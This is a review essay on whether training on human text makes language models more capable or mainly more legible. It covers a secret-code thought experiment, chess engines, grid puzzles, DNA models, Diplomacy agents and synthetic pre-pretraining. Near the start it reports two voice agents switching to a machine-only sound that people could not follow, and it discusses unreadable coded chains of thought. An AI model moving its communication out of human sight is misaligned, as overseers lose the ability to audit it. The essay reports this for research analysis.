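# What training on natural language gives a model: capability or communication with people

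## What is being asked, and can capability be told apart from communication?

A large language model is a neural network that developers train mostly on text people wrote, such as web pages, books, articles and forum threads. That text could make the model more capable, so that it reasons, plans or predicts better than a network of the same size trained on something else. Or the model's skill could come mainly from its size and the quantity of structured data it learned from, while the text mainly lets people give it instructions and read its replies. "Natural language" here means the language people speak and write, as opposed to program code, formal logic, images or gene sequences.

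In *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, a review of what language does for people and for machines, Xie and Alanwar (2026) note that researchers disagree about whether text gives a model skill or mostly serves as an interface with people. If text supplies skill, a developer who replaces it with other data gives up ability. If text is mostly an interface, the developer gives up legibility, meaning how well a human reader can follow what the model writes. Xie and Alanwar lean toward the second view. They would keep language at the model's boundary, where it meets its users, but they warn that if the model stops using language internally, people can no longer audit what happens there.

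### Training in brief

Developers first split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fixed list, the vocabulary, gives each token an index number, and the network receives the text as a sequence of these numbers. It uses each number to look up a row in a table. The row, called the token's embedding, holds adjustable values that represent the token. Many layers of arithmetic then transform the rows. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, the layers also combine information from different positions in the text, a step called attention. Finally, a second table turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

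The training target is the token that actually came next. The loss, the number that training tries to lower, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token, added up over the text:

L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

After each batch of text, the training procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. This is pretraining, the first and largest stage. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2025), in *How important is language for human-like intelligence?*, point out that predicting "morning" after "Good" takes little more than a count of word pairs, but predicting the last line of a worked sum takes more. Manning (2022), in *Human Language Understanding & Reasoning*, calls word prediction universal because grammar, connotation and facts about the world all help a network to do it better.

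A pretrained model continues text, which makes it awkward to use. In post-training, developers train it on instructions paired with good responses, or reward it for outputs that people approve or that pass automatic checks. Many models also learn to write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the final answer. Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the model can use partial results from the chain in later steps.

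### Two answers

The robotics researcher Eric Jang gives the boldest version of the view that language carries general skill. In *To Understand Language is to Understand Generalization* (2021), he writes that "the structure of language is the structure of generalization." A reader who has seen "Bob ate pizza" and "Alice ran home" can understand "Bob ran home". A robot recombines familiar parts in the same way when it stacks blocks in an arrangement absent from its training, even though the task involves no words. Stacking more blocks than ever before is like reading an unusually long book. Jang concludes that developers could "bolt" generalization from language models onto vision or robotics, and he rejects the idea that language is just a user interface for robots.

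His laboratory work gives the idea some support. A robot that received its tasks as sentence embeddings from a language model put a bottle in a tray, although it had never trained on that task or seen the two objects together. When the team used videos of people instead of sentences, they struggled for years and succeeded only after aligning the video representations with the language ones. But the sentences were also the robot's instructions, so it is hard to tell whether language made the robot more skilled or told it more clearly what to do.

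Manning argues from history that a single human may not be much cleverer than a chimpanzee, which uses tools, makes plans and has better short-term memory, but that language let groups pool their thinking. Writing, a little over five thousand years old, then carried knowledge across time and distance. Lupyan and colleagues extend this argument to machines. They treat vocabulary as a stock of abstractions that earlier speakers worked out. Their best example is number words, which very few people could invent but almost everyone can learn. On this view, a network that predicts text well ends up with a compressed model of the world as people see it. Xie and Alanwar report that the philosopher Daniel Rothschild draws a similar lesson in *Language and Thought* (2025), where he takes the success of language models at inference as a sign of how much thought language itself can carry.

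Against this, Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, argue from brain imaging and brain injury that language transmits sophisticated thinking rather than producing it. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, adds that infants and mice model their surroundings, make inferences and choose actions without language. He proposes machines in which a language model translates a sentence into a probabilistic program, which is code that describes possible situations and how likely each one is, and a separate procedure reasons over that program. The language model can then be much smaller, because it only translates. If such systems matched ordinary language models on the full range of tasks, that would be strong evidence that the reasoning need not come from text, but Tenenbaum says they are still small prototypes.

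The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Manning argues that language made brains powerful by letting them exchange messages. Fedorenko and colleagues grant that language transmits cultural knowledge, and Tenenbaum calls it a medium of thought as well as of talk. Much of the remaining disagreement is about when thinking depends on language. Fedorenko and colleagues mostly ask whether an adult mind uses language while it thinks, while Lupyan and colleagues also ask whether a mind needs language to become good at thinking. For a question about training data, the origin of a skill is what matters, and a skill could come from language even if it later works without it.

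### Four things text could supply

It helps to stop treating text as a single ingredient.

Text records knowledge such as melting points, chess openings and standard methods for evaluating integrals. A network can learn this knowledge and use it without communicating it to anyone.

Text also has statistical structure, and predicting it may train general-purpose circuits, which are parts of a network that copy an earlier pattern, track nested clauses or infer a rule from a few examples. Meaningless data might train the same circuits. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) hypothesize that text works through "its underlying structure, rather than its semantics", and they try to replace some of the text with patterns from grids of cells that update by local rules. They also object that text mixes knowledge with reasoning, which makes it hard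 to tell which of the two a model has gained.

Natural language also gives a model a medium for writing out its steps, with ready-made ways to state a hypothesis, drop it and return to an earlier step.

Finally, text is a code that people share. Xie and Alanwar describe a word as an index into a codebook. "Car" conveys a box on four wheels in a few bytes because speaker and listener have the same codebook. Their paper opens with a 2025 demonstration in which two voice agents each confirmed that the other was a machine, then switched from English to a modem-like sound that no human listener could follow. The agents could still exchange messages without the code they shared with people.

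The shared code is the only one of these contributions that is purely for communication. Recorded knowledge, trained circuits and a working medium would be useful even to a model that never communicated with people.

### A secret code for every token

A thought experiment isolates the shared code. Suppose a developer uses a secret, one-to-one code book to replace every token in a training corpus with another, then trains the same network on the result.

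A three-sentence corpus is enough to show what happens. The code book replaces "one" with "dax", "two" with "wug", "three" with "fep", "and" with "mip" and "make" with "tol".

| Original sentence | Coded sentence | Probability under the best predictor |
|---|---|---|
| one and one make two | dax mip dax tol wug | 1/3 |
| one and two make three | dax mip wug tol fep | 1/3 |
| two and one make three | wug mip dax tol fep | 1/3 |

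Two of the three original sentences open with "one", so the best predictor gives that word a probability of 2/3. The second word is always "and". After "one and", the next word is "one" half the time and "two" half the time, and the rest of the sentence is then certain. Each of the first two sentences therefore has a probability of 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3. The last sentence also has a probability of 1/3, because it opens with "two" and every word after that is certain. The loss is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, per sentence, an average of 0.32 bits for each of the fifteen tokens.

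In the coded corpus, "dax" opens two of the three sentences and "mip" is always the second word. These and all the other counts match those in the English corpus, so the fractions and the loss are the same. The two predictors also have the same skill. Given "two and one make", the first puts all its probability on "three", and given the same sum in code, "wug mip dax tol", the second puts all its probability on "fep", which is the right answer.

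A real network does more than count, but the argument carries over. Sahasrabudhe (2025), in *Reversal Invariance*, gives the general statement as a lemma on the way to a different result, about text in reverse order. Take a trained transformer with weights θ. Reorder the rows of its input table and its output table to match a code π, and leave every other weight alone. Call the new weights θ′. Then for any preceding text c and continuation z,

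p_θ(z | c) = p_θ′(π(z) | π(c))

An index number only picks out a row, and nothing later in the network depends on which number it was. The paper contains no experiments, but this step is a mathematical identity, so it doesn't require any.

The lemma shows that the coded network has an equally good counterpart, but not whether training would find it. If both runs start from the same random weights, with the second network's rows reordered to match the code, and train on the same sentences in the same order, the two networks produce matching probabilities at the first step. Their losses therefore match, and so do the corrections to their weights, row for row. The same holds at every later step. Ordinary random initialization draws all the rows from one distribution, so the reordered start is exactly as likely as the original. Apart from rounding error and the usual random variation between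 training runs, the developer gets the same network with different labels on its inputs and outputs. This requires applying the code to whole tokens, after the text has been split. If a developer scrambles the letters first and keeps the old vocabulary, words will break into odd fragments, which creates a different training problem.

Now somebody types "two and one make". The coded network has no rows for those words. If the code had instead shuffled the words of an ordinary vocabulary, an English request would select the wrong rows and reach the network as gibberish. The network could use any chain of thought as well as before, but no one else could read it. *Rashid* (2026), a study of how models pick up unfamiliar languages, found that existing models could not undo letter ciphers applied to real languages, even with explicit step-by-step instructions. Those models had learned plain text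 and were given coded text, the reverse of the case here, but in both cases a code separates the model's ability from the request.

The code is "secret" only in a limited sense, because substitution codes can be broken. The system in *Can Sequence-to-Sequence Models Crack Substitution Ciphers?* (2020) got about a fifth of the symbols wrong on ciphers of 16 characters and essentially none on ciphers of 256. In *Lexinvariant Language Models*, Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) trained models in which no symbol has a fixed meaning. Symbols get new random vectors in each training sequence, so "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" receive the same probability. A small probe, which reads information out of a model's internal activations, recovered the letter key with 99.6% accuracy by the end of a 512-token sequence. Codes over tens of thousands of tokens are much harder to break, and Huang and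 colleagues' models adapted far more slowly with a 32,000-token vocabulary. The coded network is therefore unreadable in practice to people who have not done the work of breaking the code. Anyone who holds the code book can easily make it readable with one lookup table for the input and another for the output.

Huang and colleagues' models also show a limit of the thought experiment. A fixed code doesn't make a model's predictions worse, but a code that changes with every document does, because the network has to work it out afresh each time. With single characters as symbols and 511 of them as context, their model reached a perplexity of 3.38, against 2.00 for a standard one. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among.)

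The relabelling argument proves that legibility is separable from capability, since a network can be wholly unreadable and have lost no skill. It doesn't show that text adds no capability, because the coded corpus keeps every regularity of the original, including the recorded knowledge, the structure that trains circuits and a medium for working through problems. The developer has removed the shared code but held constant everything the two camps disagree about. The argument therefore holds whether the coded network owes all of its ability to human writing or hardly any of it.

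It also doesn't settle whether the coded network understands anything. Manning thinks meaning consists of connections. Someone who hears that a shehnai is like a traditional Indian oboe has linked the word to India, reeds and music, and so has part of its meaning without ever hearing one played. Relabelling preserves all the links between words but removes their links to things outside the text. Xie and Alanwar trace a long dispute over whether the links between words are enough for meaning, with Emily Bender and Alexander Koller doubting it and Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill arguing that these links capture much of it. The two sides would describe the coded network differently, but they would have to agree on its loss.

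### One score, two unknowns

Experiments could separate capability from communication by testing whether an improvement remains when the task is posed and answered without natural language. If it does, it is a capability gain. An interface gain comes only from understanding a request in natural language or answering in it. Many tasks have a native interface, a form that needs no natural language, such as positions and moves for chess or a grid for a maze.

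Ordinary benchmarks ask questions and mark answers in English, so a model scores only if it understands the question, solves the problem and communicates its answer. A chess program that accepts only board positions, for example, gets zero on chess questions in English, however well it plays. Let c be the share of problems the model can solve and i the share of exchanges in which both the question and the answer get across, and suppose for simplicity that the two are independent. The score is then c × i. A model with c = 0.55 and i = 0.91 scores about 50%, and so does one with c = 0.91 and i = 0.55. If more training on text lifts a score from 30% to 60%, it may have doubled either c or i.

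Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, trace the confusion to a human habit of inferring good thinking from good language, and poor language from poor thinking. They propose assessing knowledge of a language's rules and patterns separately from the ability to use the language in real situations. Lupyan and colleagues object that two abilities can use separate mechanisms without being independent. They say that medical diagnosis and noun–verb agreement probably use different mechanisms inside a model, but the diagnosis still depends on language. The objection is fair, and it is a reason to define the gains by changes in performance rather than by the mechanisms behind them.

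Scores on the wordless version of a task, given through the native interface, estimate c directly. The capability gain from text is the difference in those scores between a model trained on text and a comparable one that was not. The secret code shows how two networks can differ only in interface. If the code scrambles everything except digits and arithmetic signs, then by Sahasrabudhe's lemma the coded network completes "27 + 15 =" with exactly the same probabilities as its plain-text twin, but an English word problem is noise to it.

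In real comparisons, c and i are not truly independent, because awkward wording can make a problem harder to solve as well as harder to read. Translating a task into its native form can also change how hard it is. And a model that has seen only prose may fail on a bare grid because the format is unfamiliar, which is an interface problem caused by the native format rather than the wording. A little practice in the native format before the test would reduce this problem.

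Lupyan and colleagues propose essentially this comparison, between networks that learned from language and networks that did not, on nonlinguistic versions of the same tasks. They expect the networks without language to manage the kinds of intelligence found in other animals, often better than language-trained ones, but to struggle with analogy, reasoning about other minds, and learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival. The comparison could therefore refute the claim that language builds general ability.

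### When communication is the skill

Some work has no wordless form, or only a thin one. A teacher explains fractions to a ten-year-old. A negotiator talks a supplier down.

Some parts of negotiation and tutoring can be separated from language. Offers in a negotiation can be rows of numbers, and exchanging them is enough to show whether a model makes good offers. A model can also work out from a pupil's wrong answers that the pupil forgets to carry, and choose the next sum to set, without writing any prose. Getting better at these tasks is a capability gain in the ordinary sense. Choosing the wording remains tied to language, because the model has to judge which explanation this pupil will understand or which phrase will sound like a threat.

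The secret code and the native interface give different results for that remainder. Suppose a community spoke the coded language from birth but was otherwise identical to English speakers. The coded network would teach and bargain with them exactly as well as its twin does in English. The code therefore preserves the skill of judging a listener and choosing words to suit, and removes only the match with English speakers. A wordless test removes both, so the whole loss would be counted as interface. The definitions don't cover this case, because the improvement disappears without language but does not come only from being readable.

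It is fairest to count such gains separately. They are useful, and in teaching they may be most of what a user wants, but they are poor evidence that text improves anything else. A model that learns to explain fractions well has not thereby become better at fractions. A better test is the related skill of reasoning about what another agent believes. Such problems can be posed in pictures or on a grid, without words, and they are one of the areas where Lupyan and colleagues expect wordless systems to fall short. If models trained on text do better on these wordless problems too, then what they learned from text about other minds goes beyond wording.

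## What can systems do that were never trained on natural language?

Some programs take input and produce output only in the format of their own domain. A chess engine receives positions and returns moves, and a DNA model receives and returns strings of the letters A, C, G and T. If developers train such a program without any natural-language text, any skill it gains must come from something other than language.

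### Chess

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) starts with the rules of chess and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of how the game will end. Before every move, the program uses both outputs to search a tree of possible moves and replies, concentrating on the promising branches. It generally plays the move it explored most, and it plays both sides until the game ends. Training then shifts the network's probabilities toward the moves the search explored most and its estimate toward the actual result. As the network improves, so does the search, which gives the network better moves to learn from. AlphaZero played millions of games against itself, as *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) recounts, and became stronger than any human player.

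AlphaZero never saw a human game, but in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) could read many human chess concepts from the trained network's activations. In chess, at least, a learner can find some of the abstractions that Lupyan and colleagues expect it to get from vocabulary in the game itself.

AlphaZero uses search during play, so its results don't show what a network can do alone. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a network to play without search. They collected 10 million games from the chess site Lichess and had Stockfish 16, a conventional engine, score every legal move in every position, which produced about 15 billion scores. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict these scores. It plays the move with the highest predicted score, and it reached a rating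 of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level.

*Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) points out that this work distills a search engine into a network, so the chess knowledge came from Stockfish. BT4, a transformer from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, instead learned from self-play, as AlphaZero did. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) puts it at grandmaster level even without search. The study's own match had only five games, all of which BT4 won against a player rated above 2100.

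Language models have played chess far worse than engines such as Stockfish and Leela. In chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points higher should score about ten points for each point the opponent scores. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela, and reports no known language model that plays at competition level by reasoning in words. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), a test of more than 50 language models, OpenAI's o3 at its low setting rated only 758 against engines. These ratings come from different pools of opponents, so the gap is approximate, and newer language models may well have narrowed it.

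The newest comparison comes from Queen, a chess system that combines both kinds of network and that a Princeton group released in October 2026. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) describes how a network from Leela processes the board and a small language model turns the result into a move and written reasons for it. The Leela network alone has an Elo rating of 2987, and the combined system has a rating of 2697. By the Elo formula, the Leela network would score about 84% against the combined system. Without the Leela network, the language model rates 514, and it lost all 32 of its games. Queen's playing strength therefore came from the Leela network, while the language model supplied the explanations. However, testing a small language model without the network it relied on to process the board gives only weak evidence about what a large one could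 learn.

### Grid puzzles

Chess has fixed rules, and a program can practice it indefinitely. The ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to prevent that kind of preparation. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second and apply it to a new grid.

In 2025, some very small networks did surprisingly well on ARC-AGI. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, with 27 million parameters, solved 40.3% of the first ARC-AGI set. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) then reduced the design to a two-layer network with 7 million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model, which solved 45% of the first set and 8% of the harder second set.

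The small network makes up for its size by running many times. It holds the puzzle x, a current answer y and a working vector z. As *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the procedure, each round first updates z several times and then uses it to revise the answer:

z ← f(x, y, z), repeated n times

y ← f(y, z)

The model goes through up to 16 rounds, so it can correct an early mistake later. Its intermediate steps are vectors of numbers instead of written words, which is called latent reasoning. The first model is named for its hierarchy of two networks, but *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) cites later analyses that trace most of that model's gains to the repeated rounds.

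Jolicoeur-Martineau reports that the Tiny Recursive Model beat most language models, including DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with less than 0.01% of their parameters. This shows that a network can infer rules from a few examples without being trained on natural language. The comparison is out of date, because those language models are from 2025 and such models have improved greatly since.

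The drawback of these small networks is specialization. *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) explains that developers train them from scratch on the competition's tasks, and that each network stores a separate learned embedding for each task. A language model can at least attempt an unfamiliar puzzle without the further training that the small network needs.

### Learning from examples in DNA

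A language model can attempt the puzzle because it is capable of in-context learning, which means picking up a new task from examples in its input without any change to its weights. This ability is much of why language models are broadly useful, and researchers have often attributed it to special properties of human text, such as parallel phrasing or words that appear in bursts. If they are right, a network that has never seen text shouldn't have it.

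Breslow, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Genomic Next-Token Predictors are In-Context Learners*, tested this with Evo2, a family of models that learned to predict the next letter in DNA. They compared it with Qwen3, a family of language models, in versions that had not gone through instruction tuning. The largest models they used are roughly compute-matched: training took about 2.25 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations for Evo2 40B and 3.2 × 10²⁴ for Qwen3 14B. (The B stands for billions of parameters.)

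The tasks had to fit an alphabet of four letters. Breslow and colleagues used strings of eight bits and 100 rules for transforming them, such as reversing the string or filling it with whichever bit is more common. One rule flips every bit and then sets the left half to zeros, so 01011100 becomes 00000011. For Evo2, each bit turns into a letter. If A stands for 0, C for 1 and G marks the end of an example, the model reads

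ACACCCAAAAAAAACCG

followed by more examples and finally a new string to transform. Qwen3 gets the same problem in digits, perhaps with 7 for 0 and 3 for 1. The assignment of symbols changes at random in every trial, so a model can't rely on a remembered code. An answer counts only if all eight bits are right.

| Examples in the input | Evo2 1B | Evo2 7B | Evo2 40B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
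| 1 | 13.1% | 14.5% | 15.0% | 14.0% |
| 4 | 17.1% | 17.6% | 17.6% | 16.8% |
| 16 | 22.0% | 25.2% | 26.4% | 22.9% |
| 64 | 26.5% | 32.2% | 34.5% | 32.6% |
| 128 | 30.8% | 41.0% | 41.1% | 33.8% |

Accuracy rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples. Between 1 and 128 examples, each doubling adds an average of 3.7 percentage points for Evo2 40B and 2.8 for Qwen3 14B.

Some of the early score is luck, because models that have seen few examples often guess all zeros or all ones, and about a quarter of the correct answers are one of these. Breslow and colleagues therefore compared the models with a baseline that always repeats the most common output in the examples, which doesn't improve as examples accumulate. Evo2 40B beats this baseline by a statistically significant margin from 16 examples on, so the model must be using the particular string it has to transform.

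Evo2's higher scores don't show that DNA is better training data than English. Evo2's training data consists almost entirely of long runs of a few symbols, which are rare in Qwen3's training text. Evo2 scored 62.5% on the rule that copies the string, against 12.5% for Qwen3, but Qwen3 learns copying easily when arrows and line breaks separate the examples. Qwen3's scores rose sharply when the researchers used zeros and ones, probably because its pretraining data included bit manipulation. The two model families also have different architectures. Breslow and colleagues therefore present the result as proof that Evo2 can learn in context, and don't claim that it does so better than Qwen3.

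In a more natural task for a DNA model, Evo2 7B had to decide whether a stretch of 251 letters was a promoter, a region where a cell starts reading a gene. The labels were runs of repeated letters whose meaning changed from trial to trial. Accuracy rose from 48.2%, about chance, with one example to 63.6% with 16 and 68.6% with 256. Shuffling the labels on the 16 examples lowered accuracy to 50.2%, so the model was learning from the labels. Its ability to learn from examples extended beyond the artificial bit-string test.

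This is strong evidence against the view that in-context learning needs human language. Breslow and colleagues allow that it may still depend on some property that genomes and texts share, since both are full of repeated and varied patterns. Experiments that train models on synthetic data before text can vary such properties one at a time.

### Getting ideas out of AlphaZero

AlphaZero can't explain in words why it made a move; it can only produce more moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract ideas from it that were new to people and teach them to top players.

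They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activations. For a given position, AlphaZero's search yields a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those at the same step of a rejected one. The method looks for the vector v with the smallest sum of absolute values that satisfies

v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

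Whatever v represents is at least as strong throughout the line AlphaZero chose as in the alternative. Keeping v small drives most of its entries to zero, which helps remove irrelevant detail.

This produces many vectors, most of them useless for teaching. Schut and colleagues first tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right moves in positions illustrating it, which eliminated 97.6% of the candidates. They then compared how well patterns from AlphaZero's games and from human games could reconstruct each remaining vector, and dropped the 27.1% of these that AlphaZero's patterns did not reconstruct consistently better.

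The pupils were four grandmasters: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, according to the study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023). Each first solved puzzles built on three or four concepts, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were, because the method doesn't describe them in words.

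| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). In one early puzzle, a grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first sent the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened Black's king, and then brought it back. The weakness made it possible to sacrifice the queen later for a long-term advantage.

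The study had only four players and no control group that studied other material. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. Performance improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Some knowledge probably did get across, but conveying it was hard because AlphaZero had the skill without a language it shared with the players. The researchers had to use search trees, an optimization procedure and two rounds of filtering, and even then they were teaching by example, to four of the best players in the world.

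### Playing alongside people

AlphaZero doesn't need to understand its opponent because, in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, self-play can in principle find a strategy that doesn't lose on average against any opponent. Self-play has no such guarantee in games that reward cooperation.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players move simultaneously and compete for 34 supply centers on a map of Europe. Almost nobody wins without help from other players. In the "no-press" version players can't talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu et al., 2021) describes DORA, an agent trained entirely by self-play. DORA became superhuman at a two-player version. In the full game, six copies of DORA easily beat a single agent that had learned from human games, but one DORA did badly against six such agents. Self-play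 had apparently settled on conventions that worked among copies of DORA but clashed with human ones.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept the self-play but tied it to human habits. They first trained a policy τ to imitate moves from human games. During self-play, each player then tries to maximize

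u(π) − λ D(π ‖ τ)

Here π is the player's own policy, u(π) is its expected reward, and D measures how far π departs from the human policy. λ sets the penalty for departing. The method draws λ at random for each player, so some players stay close to the human policy and others mostly maximize expected reward. The agent, Diplodocus, models the other players as members of this population but uses a low λ itself, so it can predict human moves without copying human mistakes.

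In a tournament of 200 games, each with one agent and six people, two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the available score. DORA averaged 13%, slightly below the 14.3% that an equal split among seven players would give, and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. The margins of error, about three or four points, are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best people, but the gap between Diplodocus and DORA is clear.

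Starting from human play was not enough to produce this result. In separate games among AI agents, an agent that began with human data and then trained by unrestricted self-play scored 15%, while the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%. Its play also became less like human play as it trained.

The human data in these experiments contained only moves, no language. DORA lacked knowledge of human conventions, and records of what people did were enough to supply it. Language is also a set of conventions, and Bakhtin and colleagues use it as their clearest example. Agents that could exchange free-form messages but learned only from one another would almost certainly not end up speaking English. More computation would not change this, because nothing in the game favors English over any other code that works.

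### From narrow skill to breadth

One strong chess program is enough to show that capability doesn't always require language. It provides little evidence about whether text would help with other skills, or whether a system could become broadly capable without text.

AlphaZero's training procedure is quite general, since DeepMind used it for chess, shogi and Go. But each game required its own network and training run, and the chess network can't play Go. The grid solvers have the same limit. Evo2 is the best evidence for broader ability, because a single fixed network picked up many rules it hadn't been trained on. However, the rules only rearranged or summarized eight bits, and the network still got most of the answers wrong after 128 examples.

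These systems are narrow, but that doesn't prove that breadth requires language. Chess suits self-play because a computer can enforce the rules, name the winner and generate as many games as training needs. Medicine and law offer nothing like that. Text covers both of them, along with chess and genetics, in one format that a single network can train on. Text may help produce breadth because it is the most varied record available, or because words carry abstractions that help a learner move from one subject to another. Lupyan and colleagues favor the second explanation. None of these systems had wordless training data nearly as varied as the web, so their narrowness doesn't show which explanation is right.

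## Can other data stand in for natural language?

If a model's general skills come from the kind of patterns that genomes and texts share, developers shouldn't need people to write the training data, because a short program can produce endless patterns that have no meaning.

Researchers usually test this with pre-pretraining, a short phase of training on synthetic data before pretraining on natural language. A network with random weights first spends a few hundred or a few thousand steps learning to predict the next symbol in the synthetic data. Most researchers then keep its layers but replace its embedding and output tables, since no bracket or grid pattern corresponds to an English word, and train it on text as usual. If skill comes from structure, the network should start ahead and need less text to reach the same loss, whereas if skill comes from meaning, the first phase should not help.

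### Data that mean nothing

| Data type | Short example | What prediction requires |
|---|---|---|
| Nested brackets (k-Dyck) | ( [ { } ] ) | Recalling which bracket opened last |
| Crossing brackets (k-Shuffle Dyck) | ( [ { ] ) } | Tracking every bracket still open |
| Cellular automaton | 00000100 → 00001100 → 00011100 → 00110100 | Applying an update rule |
| Removing duplicates | 1 2 2 → 1 2 | Noting which symbols have appeared |
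| Sorting | 7 2 5 → 2 5 7 | Comparing and reordering |
| Formal derivation | G→Q, F→P, G∨F, therefore Q∨P | Choosing a valid next step |

The k in k-Dyck is the number of bracket types. With 128 types, the numbers 0 to 127 are opening brackets, and adding 128 to any of them gives its closing partner, so 209 closes 81. Nested brackets resemble nested clauses. In "the dog that the cat scratched barked", the inner pair, "cat" and "scratched", closes before the outer pair, "dog" and "barked". The shuffled version lets pairs cross, as related words do in some Swiss German sentences.

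In the automaton example, a cell becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbor was 1, except that three 1s in a row turn the middle cell into 0. Lee and colleagues used a richer version, a 12 × 12 grid of cells in ten colors. A small neural network with random weights sets each cell's next color from the three-by-three block around it. Each training sequence uses a different random network, so the model has to infer the rule from the grids it has seen so far instead of memorizing one. To avoid repetitive sequences, they compressed each one with gzip and kept only those whose compressed size was more than half the original.

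To create a derivation, a program starts from a goal such as Q∨P and works backward through a library of 247 logical rules to find premises that would prove it. The model receives the premises, the steps so far and the goal, and predicts the next step. Symbols are renamed at random so that the model can't rely on particular letters. Researchers have also tried other sources, such as the sequences sampled from random recurrent networks in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026).

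### The gains

In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 160 million parameters on sequences of brackets before training it on about 665 million tokens of web text. Crossing brackets lowered its final loss on text the most. Random strings raised the loss, and strings that repeat themselves, such as 123123, didn't help either. Imitation data that matched how often short runs of brackets occur but ignored the matching rule worked less well than real bracket sequences. About 500 steps of training on crossing brackets worked best, and longer training on them made the network worse at text.

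They then tried a network with a billion parameters. Without brackets, it trained on 1.63 billion tokens of text. With about 30 million tokens of brackets first, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. Each bracket token saved roughly 17 tokens of text, although this was a single run.

*Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) includes a rare test that involves no language. A two-layer network was given 30 pairs of symbols, then one symbol from a pair, and had to return its partner. Networks trained only on this task got about 10% right, while those first warmed up on brackets got 98%. Shuffling the symbols in the warm-up data removed the benefit. The warm-up improved capability, but such gains depend on the warm-up data and the task. On addition with reversed digits, warming up on automaton data raised accuracy from 76% to 91%, while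 warming up on a task of removing duplicates lowered it to 45%.

Jiang and colleagues next tested how much ordinary training data procedural data could replace. After 2.1 million procedural tokens, a model matched the baseline's loss with 55% of the usual web text or 67% of the usual code. For informal mathematics, it matched the baseline with 86% of the usual data after 10.4 million procedural tokens.

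Lee and colleagues worked at a larger scale, training models with up to 3 billion parameters on 164 million automaton tokens and then on web text, mathematics or code. The models' final perplexity was 4–6% lower in the main comparisons than that of models without the automaton phase, and they reached the baseline's final perplexity up to 1.6 times as fast. Automaton data also worked better than text in the first phase, even though the text models trained on 1.6 billion tokens, almost ten times as many, and kept their trained embeddings. The automaton model's perplexity was 5% lower than that of a model first trained on curated educational text.

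They suggest two reasons. The first is that a network new to text starts by learning shallow local patterns, such as which words tend to follow each other, whereas automata offer no such shortcuts. The second is that each automaton sequence follows a new rule, while much of the web is repetitive. In-context learning needs circuits such as attention heads that search for an earlier match to the current pattern, and the trained networks had 22 times as many of these heads as untrained networks.

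The effect on reasoning was smaller. On GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, the share of problems the model solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 36.6% to 37.9%. On BigBench-Lite, a collection of mixed reasoning tasks, the score with four attempts rose from 25.9% to 36.5%.

The two groups disagree about which layers hold the useful learning. Lee and colleagues reset parts of the network before the text phase and found that resetting the attention layers did the most damage, for both text and code. Jiang and colleagues found that attention mattered most for pure code, but that the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, accounted for more of the benefit for natural language. If pre-pretraining builds one general reasoning circuit, its location is still unclear.

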